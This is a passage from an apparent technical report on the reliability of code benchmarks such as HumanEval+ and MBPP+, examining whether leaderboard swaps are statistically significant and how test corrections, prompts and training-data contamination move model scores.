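More accurate verdicts could still help if they widened the gaps between good and bad models. crux-eval checked for this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in score between two sizes of the same model series, divided by the standard deviation of that difference and adjusted to represent one doubling of size. A ratio of 1 means that doubling a model's size typically raises its score by one standard deviation.

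The ratio fell with EvalPlus's tests, from 1.12 to 0.50 on HumanEval and from 1.98 to 1.66 on MBPP. This can happen because added tests shrink the signal while the number of tasks stays the same. In the first experiment, for example, they cut Code Llama 34B's lead over the 7B version from 23 tasks to 14. The drop on MBPP may also come from tasks that no model solves, since these cannot separate the models. They make up 9.5% of tasks on MBPP+, compared with 2.4% with the original tests. The ratios are medians over a limited number of model series, so the drop on HumanEval may be partly noise.

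MBPP has a much higher ratio than HumanEval even though it contains more faulty tasks. Crux-eval attributes this to MBPP's larger number of tasks, and found no measurable benefit from better tasks or tests when the number of tasks stays the same. It also reports that larger models rank above smaller ones in every model series on MBPP+, while on HumanEval+ some larger models rank below smaller ones, including in the Claude 3 and CodeGen2 series.

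In EvalPlus's early leaderboard data, larger models score higher on MBPP+ within the CodeGen, CodeT5+, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder families. The one exception is that Code-13B beats Code-33B by one task. On HumanEval+, Code-13B leads by four tasks.

The added tests reversed the order of two CodeGen2 models. The 16B model solves 32 tasks to the 7B model's 30 on the original HumanEval, but 27 to 29 on HumanEval+. The unfinished 16B model may not be the better one, but a difference of two tasks in either direction is far too small to tell.

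CRUXEval suggests giving partial credit as one way to get more information from each task. A program that passes the weak tests but fails a strong one is usually better than one that fails both kinds, but HumanEval+ scores them the same. Scoring each test separately could reduce the noise without adding tasks.

### The leaderboard's swaps against these thresholds

The evidence for a swap is strong only if both the original lead and the new one are too large to be luck. None of the 18 swaps in the HumanEval top 20 has even one lead that large. Among these swaps, the largest lead on the original tests is GPT-4's 3.0 points over GPT-4-Turbo, but even the most favourable pair needed 4.9 points to rule out luck. With the added tests, the largest lead is Phind-CodeLlama's 4.6 points over WhiteRabbitNeo, and the most favourable pair needed 6.7.

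The thresholds are slightly less exact for MBPP because Eval Arena used a newer version of the benchmark. EvalPlus removed 21 broken tasks in April 2024, which left 378 of the original 399 and raised scores by about four points. Having fewer tasks increases the noise by only about 3%, so the comparison with the older leaderboard is still reasonable.

Among the top 15 models on MBPP, no pair that swapped order is more than 2.0 points apart with the added tests, which is less than half the smallest significant difference of 4.2. With the original tests, the smallest significant difference was 3.7 points, and only one of the swapped pairs was that far apart. WhiteRabbitNeo led DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct by 15 tasks, or about 3.8 points. That lead could be real, though some leads as large as 5.8 points were not significant. DeepSeek-Coder leads by only three tasks with the added tests, so they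 may have removed a real lead, but they don't show that DeepSeek-Coder is better.

The swaps in the 2025 and 2026 reports fare no better, since none of their gaps exceeded 2.4 points on either set of tests.

Much of the rest of the ranking is uncertain too. Of the 190 pairs of models in the HumanEval top 20, 70 are at least 11 tasks apart on HumanEval+, the smallest gap that can be significant. Only 37 are more than 16 tasks apart, the range in which every pair in Eval Arena differed significantly. So with either set of tests, the leaderboard can show that GPT-4-Turbo is better than Phind-CodeLlama, but not which of the eight models in the middle is best.

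A gap below the threshold means that 164 tasks are too few to rank the two models, not that they are equally good. Phind-CodeLlama may well be better than ChatGPT at this kind of exercise, and its six-task lead is weak evidence that it is.

### Whether two models' false-pass rates differ

Asking whether the weak tests inflated one model's score more than another's is different from asking which model is better. The first question is sometimes easier to answer because it involves only the programs that passed the original tests.

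In the first experiment, 7 of Phind-CodeLlama's 117 passes were false, and 16 of ChatGPT's 120. The rates are 6.0% and 13.3%. To test the difference, first pool the two models to get a common rate, which is 23 out of 237, or 9.7%. If both models had this rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{0.097 \times 0.903 \times \left(\frac{1}{117} + \frac{1}{120}\right)} \approx 0.038$$

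The observed difference, 0.0735, is about 1.9 times its standard error. A ratio (z) of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05, and here p is about 0.06, or about 0.09 with the usual correction for small counts. This is some evidence that the original tests favoured ChatGPT, and it is stronger than the evidence that Phind is the better model.

This calculation treats the two sets of false passes as independent, but both models worked on the same tasks. Task-by-task results would allow a sign test on the tasks where exactly one model had a false pass. If the models shared no false passes, the split would be 16 to 7 and p would be about 0.09. If they shared four, the split would be 12 to 3 and p would be about 0.04. The overlap alone could therefore determine whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

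Two other facts weaken the evidence that these two models have different false-pass rates. This pair is one of 325 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and if every model had the same false-pass rate, roughly 18 pairs would still reach a z of 1.9 by chance. After EvalPlus corrected its tests, ChatGPT had only 11 false passes, which lowers z to about 0.9 and raises p to about 0.36.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Turbo gives a result similar to the original Phind comparison. GPT-4 had 15 false passes out of 145 and GPT-4-Turbo had 6 out of 140, so z is 1.96, almost exactly the threshold for significance at the 5% level. But neither model led by more than five tasks on either set of tests. It is quite possible that the original tests favoured GPT-4 and that the two models are about equally good.

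#### All the top models together

A single pair of models can look striking because someone picked it out, so it is fairer to check whether false-pass rates vary more than chance would produce across all 20 models at the top of the HumanEval leaderboard. Together, 8.1% of their passes are false. If each model had that rate, most would have about 7 to 13 false passes. The actual counts range from 6 to 15 or 16.

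A chi-squared test measures how far the models' false-pass counts spread around what a common rate would produce. For these 20 models the statistic is about 15 or 16, while chance alone would give 19 on average (p is about 0.7). For the 15 MBPP models it is about 12, while chance would give 14. Chance could therefore explain the differences in false-pass rate among the leading models on either benchmark. The test is somewhat lenient because the models tend to make the same mistakes, which should make their totals more alike than if their mistakes were independent.

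Agreement between the two benchmarks is better evidence that some of the differences are real. For the 14 models in both tables, the correlation between false-pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP is about 0.63, which would be significant if the models were independent (p is about 0.02). The rank correlation is only 0.44, which is not significant. Several of the models also share a DeepSeek or Code Llama base, so there are fewer than 14 independent cases.

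Wang recommends combining benchmarks by adding their z values and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct and XwinCoder-34B swap places on both benchmarks, and the difference in their false-pass rates gives a z of about 1.6 on each, which is not significant. Combined, z is about 2.3 and p about 0.02, though this slightly overstates the evidence because the pair was singled out after the results were in. DeepSeek's final lead is four tasks on each benchmark, well short of either threshold. There is therefore fairly good evidence that XwinCoder gained more from the weak tests, but not that it is the weaker model.

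### What averaging many programs would change

One way to reduce the noise without writing new tasks is to have each model write many programs per task. Wang divides the noise in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks. Prediction noise comes from the model's choice of answer, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The two add up as variances, which are squared standard errors:

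$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Averaging a model's results over K programs per task divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged, so a large K removes most of the prediction noise.

Greedy decoding makes the scores repeatable but doesn't reduce the noise. It gives one answer per task, and a slightly different prompt or version of the model could give another. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding short programs, show that the total noise is about the same at a temperature of 0.2 as at 0.8, though more of it counts as data noise at the lower temperature. The greedy scores on EvalPlus's leaderboard therefore include the full noise.

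Wang's example is HumanEval, with models that solve about half the tasks. "Unpaired" means comparing only the two models' totals, and "paired" means comparing their results task by task.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one program per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one program per task | 4 points | 8 points |
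| Paired and averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing two models task by task helps because models of similar ability tend to find the same tasks hard, so a difficult selection of tasks lowers both scores. Averaging over several attempts at each task helps because much of the remaining difference between two models comes from luck in individual attempts. Using both methods cuts the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

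Averaging over ten programs per task can give most of the benefit of averaging over hundreds. Suppose the standard error for a pair of models is 4 points with one program per task and would fall to 1.5 points with unlimited programs. Ten programs per task would lower the smallest detectable difference from 7.8 points to 3.7, and 200 would lower it to 3.0. Lowering it much further would require more tasks.

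The gain can be much larger for closely related models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the results website for Wang's project, lists a typical standard error of 1.9 points for the difference between two models on SWE-bench Verified, of which only 0.22 is data noise. Those models are checkpoints (saved stages) from training runs, and nearly the same tasks are hard for them. Comparing two models from different companies would involve more data noise.

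Liu and colleagues sampled 200 programs per task, so the lower thresholds apply to their sampled scores. Phind-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by 2.2 points on the original tests, near the bottom of Wang's range, and by 4.5 points with the added tests, just above it. This is better evidence for Phind than the greedy run provides, but it isn't evidence of a reversal, because Phind leads on both sets of tests. Averaging also can't correct for a difference in set-up, such as ChatGPT's unfavourable temperature. In the four swaps that occur under sampling, the original leads are too small to distinguish from chance, even after averaging.

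Averaging also changes what the score measures. Wang gives the example of one model that solves every task 60% of the time and another that solves every task 90% of the time. Both could score 100% if each wrote many answers and submitted the most common one. The average depends on consistency, which matters more to someone who will run the first program a model writes than to someone who can check several. Wang also found that distilled models tend to be less consistent than other models with the same average score, so a distilled model's rank could depend on how its developers use it.

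No one has published sampled scores for the whole leaderboard. If the gaps between models were the same as in the greedy scores, only one of the 18 pairs that swapped places in the HumanEval top 20 would be more than two points apart on both sets of tests. That pair is GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, with gaps of 3.0 and 2.4 points. Both gaps fall within Wang's range of 2 to 4 points, so sampling might or might not settle which model is better.

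## How corrections to the tests and changes of prompt move the ranking

EvalPlus has corrected its added tests several times since 2023, and different researchers often use different prompts to score the same model. Most swaps in rank depend on a difference of only a few tasks, and either kind of change can move a score by more than that.

### Corrections to HumanEval+

A correct program can fail an added test because the contract lets in an input that the task description never covered, because the reference solution gives a wrong output, or because the time limit is too short. EvalPlus has had to fix all of these. The release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, list the following changes to HumanEval+ after its first release:

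| EvalPlus release | Contracts, inputs and prompts | Reference answers and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | Contracts of seven tasks | Reference for task 140; minimum time per test raised from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds |
| 0.1.7 | Contracts of three tasks; extreme inputs removed from task 32 | – |
| 0.2.0 | Contracts of seven tasks, tests of four, prompt of task 114 | – |
| 0.2.1 | – | Expected answers for task 32; minimum time raised to 0.5 seconds |
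| 0.3.1 (October 2024) | Further contracts, tasks not named | Further expected answers, tasks not named |

The notes list 19 tasks, or 12% of the benchmark. Task 32, which asks for a zero of a polynomial, needed changes in three releases in a row. Before these changes, Liu and colleagues had already rewritten HumanEval's reference solutions after finding ten cases of wrong logic, five missed edge cases and three functions that were too slow.

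Removing an unfair input or allowing more time can only turn fails into passes, but correcting a reference solution can also turn passes into fails. The table above includes greedy scores from the first experiment for 16 models. For 15 of them, EvalPlus's early 2024 leaderboard data has the same score on the original tests, which suggests that EvalPlus rescored the same programs. With the added tests, ten of the 15 score higher in the leaderboard data than in the paper, and five score the same.

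### How WizardCoder lost its lead over ChatGPT

The gains were uneven. These are the numbers of tasks passed by some of the models:

| Model | Original tests | With added tests, 2023 paper | With added tests, early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 130 | +5 |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 109 | +5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 120 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
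| Code Llama 34B | 85 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Code Llama 13B | 70 | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 26 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 24 | 21 | 23 | +2 |

ChatGPT's score on the augmented tests rose from 63.4 to 66.5, and GPT-4's rose from 76.2 to 79.3. The five additional tasks ChatGPT passed put it ahead of WizardCoder and cut Phind's lead over it to one task.

The two published reversals among small models still hold, and SantaCoder's lead over InCoder 6.7B grew from one task to three. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that two open models overtake ChatGPT, but only one of them, Phind, is still ahead.

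#### Why ChatGPT's score rose

The release notes don't explain the rise, because they list corrections without saying which models' results changed. They do narrow the possibilities a little.

The first loosening of the time limit can't explain ChatGPT's gain, since the 2023 paper already used the 0.2-second minimum. The later increase to 0.5 seconds could explain it if some of ChatGPT's programs were correct but slow. Releases 0.1.7 to 0.2.1 also changed 15 named tasks, and ChatGPT may have written correct programs for several of them that failed on unfair inputs. WizardCoder and Phind would then have gained nothing because they had already passed those tasks or failed them for other reasons.

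The paper's comparison may also have been uneven from the start, with ChatGPT judged by an older set of tests than WizardCoder. ChatGPT's and GPT-4's greedy scores are the same in the paper's earlier version, which did not include WizardCoder, so EvalPlus could have carried them over. But ChatGPT's sampled score changed from 61.7 to 62.5 between the two versions, so EvalPlus rescored at least some of its programs. The Code Llama models, like WizardCoder, first appear in the later version, and they gained two or three tasks afterwards. The way EvalPlus judged programs must therefore also have changed after WizardCoder was added.

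GPT-4's score seems to have risen in steps. In a sample run in EvalPlus's user instructions, GPT-4 passes the usual 145 tasks on the original tests and 126 with the added ones, compared with 125 in the paper and 130 on the leaderboard. The notes alone aren't enough to establish the cause, but EvalPlus published the programs written by the first 14 models it tested, and rescoring them with each version of the tests would show which tasks made the difference.

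#### Mixing versions

Comparing ChatGPT's score from the paper with another model's score from the leaderboard can create a false reversal in ranking. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct and speechless-coder-ds-6.7B both score below ChatGPT on the original tests. On the augmented tests, their leaderboard scores are 65.2 and 64.6, so both appear to overtake ChatGPT if its score is taken from the paper (63.4), but not if it is taken from the leaderboard (66.5).

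### Faulty tasks in MBPP

EvalPlus made a larger correction to MBPP+ in April 2024, when it removed 21 tasks. According to its notice to users, the tests that these tasks had inherited from MBPP were wrong. EvalPlus also improved its checking of outputs in the same update.

Most of the four-point rise in scores after the 21 tasks were removed comes from dividing by a smaller total. A model that had failed all 21 still passes the same number of tasks, but out of 378 instead of 399. Its score is multiplied by 399/378, or 1.056, which turns 75% into 79.2% and 50% into 52.8%. If every model had failed all 21, the ranking would stay the same.

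Comparing scores across the two versions can mislead, because a four-point shift is twice the largest final gap between any two models that swapped places in the leaderboard's top 15 on MBPP. It would bring WizardCoder-33B, which scored 66.9 on the old version, roughly level with GPT-4-Turbo at 70.7. EvalPlus's notes on the leaderboard page leave the version unclear. They name the new version of MBPP+ but still describe it as having 399 tasks.

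#### What the audit found

Removing 21 tasks did not remove every fault. For Eval-Arena, crux-eval searched for tasks that better models tend to fail and worse models tend to pass, which is a sign that something is wrong with the task. Its lead researcher then inspected the ten most suspicious MBPP tasks by hand and judged seven of them faulty:

- the reference answer is wrong in task 459;
- an example contradicts the instruction in tasks 102, 581 and 615;
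- the description leaves too much open in tasks 87, 558 and 559.

Task 581 asks for the surface area of a square pyramid, given its base edge and height. One of its tests expects 33 for an edge of 3 and a height of 4. That is correct only if 4 is the slant height, measured up the middle of a sloping face, because the base then contributes 9 and the four faces 24. If 4 is the ordinary vertical height, the slant height is about 4.27 and the area is 34.6, so a model that correctly calculates the area from the vertical height fails the test. According to crux-eval, Claude and GPT models gave answers that were "less wrong" than the reference.

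The other contradictions are simpler. Task 102 asks for camel case, which normally starts with a lowercase letter, but its example starts with a capital. Task 615 asks for the average of each tuple in a group, but its expected output averages all the first items, then all the second items, and so on.

These faults affect the ranking in different ways. When the original tests contradict the instruction, a program that follows the instruction fails both suites, which lowers both of the model's scores but hardly changes its false-pass rate. A wrong reference solution distorts the comparison between the two scores more, because EvalPlus uses it to compute the expected output of every added test. A correct program can then pass the original tests, fail dozens of added ones, and count as a false pass.

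Contamination can raise a model's score when the reference solution is wrong, because a model that has memorised the wrong answer gets credit for it and one that answers correctly loses a point. On tasks 459 and 615, CodeGen-6B, CodeT5+ 6B and a Cohere model reproduced the incorrect reference solution, while most other models gave the correct answer.

Seven of 378 tasks account for 1.9 percentage points of a score, almost as much as the largest final gap among those MBPP swaps. The effect on the gap between any two models is probably much smaller, because both would usually fail some of the same faulty tasks. The search picked out the tasks most likely to be faulty, so finding faults in seven out of ten doesn't mean that most of MBPP is broken. On HumanEval, the search found fewer suspicious tasks, and all of them passed inspection.

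In June 2024, EvalPlus corrected the references for tasks 102, 459 and 559 and credited Eval-Arena. A later release improved more contracts and expected answers but didn't name the tasks, so it's unclear whether they include the other four.

### WizardCoder's two scores

A model's score can change because a corrected test grades the same program differently, or because a new prompt leads the model to write a different program. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, a set of rewritten HumanEval tasks, and also scored 51 models on HumanEval and HumanEval+. WizardCoder-34B solved 19 fewer tasks in their run than in EvalPlus's, even though both runs used greedy decoding and Xia and Zhang had also worked on EvalPlus.

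| Source of WizardCoder-34B's score | Decoding | Original score | Augmented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, paper | Sampled | 71.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Greedy | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Sampled | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Xia and colleagues | Greedy | 61.6 | 54.3 |

Luo and colleagues also give 73.2 in their model card. The scores fall into two groups about ten points apart, and EvoEval's greedy run scored almost the same as EvalPlus's sampled run. The two low runs probably share some feature of their set-up that the others lack, since chance is unlikely to produce this pattern. None of the papers identifies that feature.

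#### What can differ between runs

The prompt is an obvious possible explanation. Luo and colleagues recommend a fixed prompt format for WizardCoder that begins with a sentence introducing the instruction. Both research groups say that, in general, they followed the makers' guidance, but they still had to choose details such as how to word the request around the function's name and docstring.

Users can also test a model with a chat prompt instead of plain completion by accident. EvalPlus's current software checks the model's files for a chat template and uses a chat prompt if it finds one. A base model that comes with a template therefore gets a chat prompt unless the user turns it off. This can raise its score considerably, as it did for the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model.

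Code extraction also causes differences. A chat model often surrounds its function with explanations, and a base model may keep writing after the function ends, so software has to cut out the right part. In the Hugging Face instructions for the later WizardCoder-33B, the developers' own script processes the output before EvalPlus scores it. The script's "add_prompt" option presumably puts the task's opening lines back in front of the answer. In some HumanEval tasks, those lines include an import, and an otherwise correct function crashes without it.

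The version of Python also matters. EvalPlus moved its standard testing environment to Python 3.10 because some models might use syntax that older versions reject. Developers rarely publish all these details, and an independent project listed on Ecosyste.ms gives that as the reason some of its HumanEval scores don't match the official ones.

The model itself may also differ, especially if it is proprietary. Luo and colleagues' model card ranks WizardCoder-34B second on HumanEval with a score of 73.2, ahead of GPT-4, by using a score of 67.0 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. EvalPlus reports 88.4 for the May 2023 version, which would put GPT-4 ahead of WizardCoder.

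#### What survives a change of set-up

Fourteen of the 16 open instruction-tuned models in the leaderboard's HumanEval top 20 also appear in the run by Xia and colleagues. On the original tests alone, the two runs rank 22 of the 91 pairs of these models in opposite orders. Adding hundreds of tests per task swaps only 11 of those pairs on the leaderboard, so redoing the run reordered the models about twice as much as adding tests did.

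False-pass rates held up much better. The table covers ten of the models, with rates calculated from the numbers of tasks passed.

| Model | Original passes, EvalPlus | Original passes, EvoEval run | False-pass rate, EvalPlus | False-pass rate, EvoEval run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-33B | 131 | 121 | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| speechless-codellama-34B | 127 | 123 | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 126 | 126 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
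| XwinCoder-34B | 124 | 113 | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-instruct-v1.5 | 123 | 113 | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| code-millenials-34B | 122 | 120 | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| WizardCoder-34B | 120 | 101 | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 117 | 116 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Magicoder-S-CL-7B | 116 | 115 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct | 107 | 104 | 8.4% | 4.8% |

The rate changes by less than one percentage point for eight of the ten models. WizardCoder-34B's rate barely changes even though the model passes 19 fewer tasks, and in both runs the weak tests inflated its score about twice as much as Phind's. But the two models swap places only in EvalPlus's run. On the original tests, WizardCoder leads Phind by three tasks in that run and trails it by 15 in the other, where Phind is ahead with or without the added tests.

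### Twenty-seven prompts for the same tasks

Comparing two laboratories' runs can't isolate the prompt, because so much else may differ. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, from September 2026, varies the wording on purpose. It describes a test of five OpenAI models on the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, using every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency:

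- The model could answer freely, or had to put its code in JSON or XML, two standard formats for structured data.
- The prompt gave no persona, called the model a developer, or described a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- The prompt contained no appeal, a request for care, or an emergency in which a live system was down and someone's job was at risk.

That makes 27 prompts and 22,140 programs. The table gives the augmented scores.

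| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 90.2 | 83.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 87.8 | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| o3-mini | 59.8 | 91.5 | 59.8 | 31.7 |

With the plain prompt o3-mini comes last, 14 points behind GPT-4o-mini. If each model gets its best prompt, o3-mini comes first.

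Nearly all of this comes from o3-mini's score of 59.8 with the plain prompt. Its scores with the other 26 prompts were between about 77 and 92, a range of about 15 points, much like GPT-4o-mini's. The study's explanation is that o3-mini reasons privately before it answers, and that a required format gives it a template to fill in.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well, because adding a persona or an appeal for care raised the score to at least 77 without any required format. The plain prompt seems to have been little more than the function's opening lines. It may not have made clear what o3-mini should return, or it may have produced answers from which the software could not extract the code. Extraction problems in the same study brought the pass rate close to zero when models put code inside JSON, until the researchers corrected for mishandled line breaks.

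The settings for o3-mini also differed. It ran at temperature 1, the only value it accepts, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 512. Random variation at that temperature might move a score by a few points, but a 17-point change is unlikely.

The ranges for the other four models can also mislead, because the gap between the best and worst of 27 scores is large even when most scores are close together. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical score is about a quarter of the range from the average. That is 1.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 3.7 for GPT-4o-mini, or between two and six tasks, still enough to reverse a lead as small as Phind's over ChatGPT.

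A change of wording matters most for a ranking when it affects the models differently, as it did here. Averaged over personas and urgency, requiring JSON lowered GPT-4o's score from 83.6 to 81.0 and requiring XML raised it to 86.0, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed between 87.6 and 88.6. GPT-4.1-mini's lead over GPT-4o was 7.6 points with JSON and 2.2 with XML. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.1-mini by 1.6 points without a required format but trailed it by 0.4 with JSON.

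The study's main claim is that instructions which are harmless separately can do damage together. For GPT-4o-mini, JSON, the senior persona and the request for care together gave 73.2, when adding up their separate effects predicted 85.4. But the prediction depends heavily on the plain-prompt score:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{JSON alone} + \text{persona alone} + \text{urgency alone} - 2 \times \text{plain prompt}$$

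If the plain prompt's score were three points too low by chance, every prediction would be six points too high. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.3 points lower with the plain prompt than its average over all the prompts without a required format, so part of the apparent damage may come from a plain-prompt score that was low by chance.

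## What new and rewritten problems show about the same models

HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's tasks, which have been on the internet since 2021. A model trained on a task and its solution can pass that task without being able to solve a similar one that wasn't in its training data. Researchers can't detect this by adding more tests to each task, so they have searched the training data for copies of the tasks and tried the models on new problems.

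### Why added tests miss learned answers

An answer that a model learned from its training data is usually a correct program, so it passes both the original tests and all the added ones. Contamination therefore raises both scores by about the same number of tasks. It also lowers the false-pass rate, because it adds correct programs to the model's passes without adding false passes.

Training a model on the answers to test tasks can change a ranking. Suppose model A passes 80 tasks, 12 of them with incorrect code. Further training then teaches it the answers to 30 tasks it used to fail. Model B has seen none of the tasks.

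| | Passes, original tests | False passes | False-pass rate | Passes, with added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before contamination | 80 | 12 | 15.0% | 68 |
| A, after learning 30 answers | 110 | 12 | 10.9% | 98 |
| B | 112 | 16 | 14.3% | 96 |

A model that rises on HumanEval+ may be more contaminated than the models it overtakes, even though it looks like a more careful programmer. If it memorized a correct published solution, reproducing that solution would pass the added tests too. The main exception is a task whose published solution is wrong, because a model that reproduced it could fail the added tests.

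*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much training on HumanEval itself can raise a model's score. The 7B and 13B versions of Code Llama went from 32.9 and 36.0 to 100. Training on rephrased copies, which kept the meaning of each program but changed its names, style and implementation, gave scores of 67.7 and 81.1. Even copies translated into C raised the scores to 45.7 and 48.2.

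A score of 81.1 would have tied for third place among the original scores on EvalPlus's early leaderboard. Yang and colleagues deliberately contaminated their models with rephrased copies of the whole benchmark, so accidental contamination would probably raise scores less. But the usual filters, which look for shared runs of text, missed the rephrased copies.

### Traces of the benchmarks in training data

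HumanEval's tasks are hard to keep out of training data. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the benchmark's prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, The Pile and The Stack, for the benchmarks' solutions. They counted a program as a match if it had the same text as a solution, or the same structure with different variable names. The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's, and The Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%.

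Models did much better on the matched tasks. StarCoderBase, which trained on The Stack, solved about 20 of the 31 matched HumanEval tasks but only 30 of the other 133. Pythia-12B, which trained on The Pile, solved about 10 of its 20 matched tasks and 6 of the other 144.

Some of this must be because simple tasks have short solutions that many programmers write in the same way. But StarCoderBase did better on the MBPP tasks in its training data than on the rest, while Pythia and CodeGen-NL generally did worse on those same tasks. StarCoderBase's better results on them therefore look more like memorization than a sign that the tasks were easier.

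Riddell and colleagues found that the three models stayed in the same order when the matched tasks were removed. As they point out, this is weak evidence about rankings in general because it covers only three models. All three are also base models, and StarCoderBase was far ahead to begin with.

Instruction-tuned and proprietary models have also been exposed to HumanEval problems. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises that GPT-3.5 generated for instruction tuning. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training data included 25% of HumanEval.

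For most proprietary models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included the benchmark problems. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) notes that a benchmark cannot be compared with undisclosed training data, and that inferring from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text is still an open problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Keep Evaluation Fair* that an earlier method for code benchmarks, based on how predictable the code was to a model, was right only 40% to 50% of the time.

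Their own method trains a stand-in model on half of a benchmark, so that they know which tasks it has seen. A classifier learns how the model's answers to those tasks differ from its other answers. The classifier flagged over 65% of 108 tasks from another benchmark, APPS, known to be in StarCoder's training data. StarCoder-7B's score on those 108 tasks was 4.9 times its score on the other APPS tasks.

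*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found no sign of direct training on benchmarks in most of the recent models it examined, although some results could reflect partial leaks or training on closely related material. The benchmarks it discusses mostly cover mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so it offers little evidence about HumanEval.

### Contest problems newer than the training data

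Testing models on new problems avoids the need to inspect their training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each. It scored 52 models, averaging results over ten programs per problem. It compared them on only the 349 problems published from September 2023 on, because these were too recent for most of the models to have seen.

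Jain and colleagues compared scores on the easy contest problems and HumanEval+ and found a correlation of 0.72, which they call moderate. Base models and proprietary models scored about equally well on both. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on the contest problems. The most extreme case is DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct, which scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy problems, though the paper's full list of results gives the second score as 22.9%.

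The DeepSeek-Coder models show where the gap begins. The HumanEval+ scores below come from EvalPlus's early 2024 leaderboard data, and the contest scores come from the full list.

| DeepSeek-Coder | HumanEval+, base | HumanEval+, tuned | Easy contest problems, base | Easy contest problems, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 25.6 | 59.8 | 17.3 | 22.9 |
| 6.7B | 39.6 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 33B | 44.5 | 75.0 | 39.4 | 55.6 |

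Instruction tuning added more than 30 points at every model size on HumanEval+, but only 6 to 16 points on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. Different prompts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the base models received a worked example on LiveCodeBench but not on HumanEval+. For comparison, GPT-4-Turbo scored 81.7 and 84.4 on the two benchmarks.

A low contest score can have causes other than overfitting. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct scored 65.2 on HumanEval+ but 7.8 on the easy contest problems, where the 7B version scored 28.6. A 70B model is unlikely to be that much worse than a 7B one, so the prompt or the code extraction probably failed.

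The problems' release dates also give direct evidence of contamination, though for contest problems rather than HumanEval. DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. Its training data probably included LeetCode problems and their solutions, since its results on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly steady.

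GPT-4o, a proprietary model, also scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended. Another study, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites, describes a "cliff like decline" for GPT-4, also proprietary, on newer contest problems of medium or high difficulty.

### HumanEval's tasks rewritten

Contest problems differ from HumanEval in many ways besides their date. Xia and colleagues, whose rerun of HumanEval gave WizardCoder its lower score, stayed closer to HumanEval in their own benchmark, EvoEval. They had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval's tasks in five ways, with 100 new tasks for each, and tested the same 51 models. GPT-4 also wrote the solutions, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

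| Kind of rewriting | What changes | Average drop from HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | extra requirements or steps | 58.7% |
| Creative | an unusual story around the task | 50.2% |
| Subtle | one small change | 5.0% |
| Combine | two tasks become one | 78.1% |
| Tool use | a harder task comes with helper functions | 4.9% |

The average over all five is 39.4%, and individual models range from 19.6% to 47.7%. Most of this is because three of the five kinds make the tasks harder or stranger.

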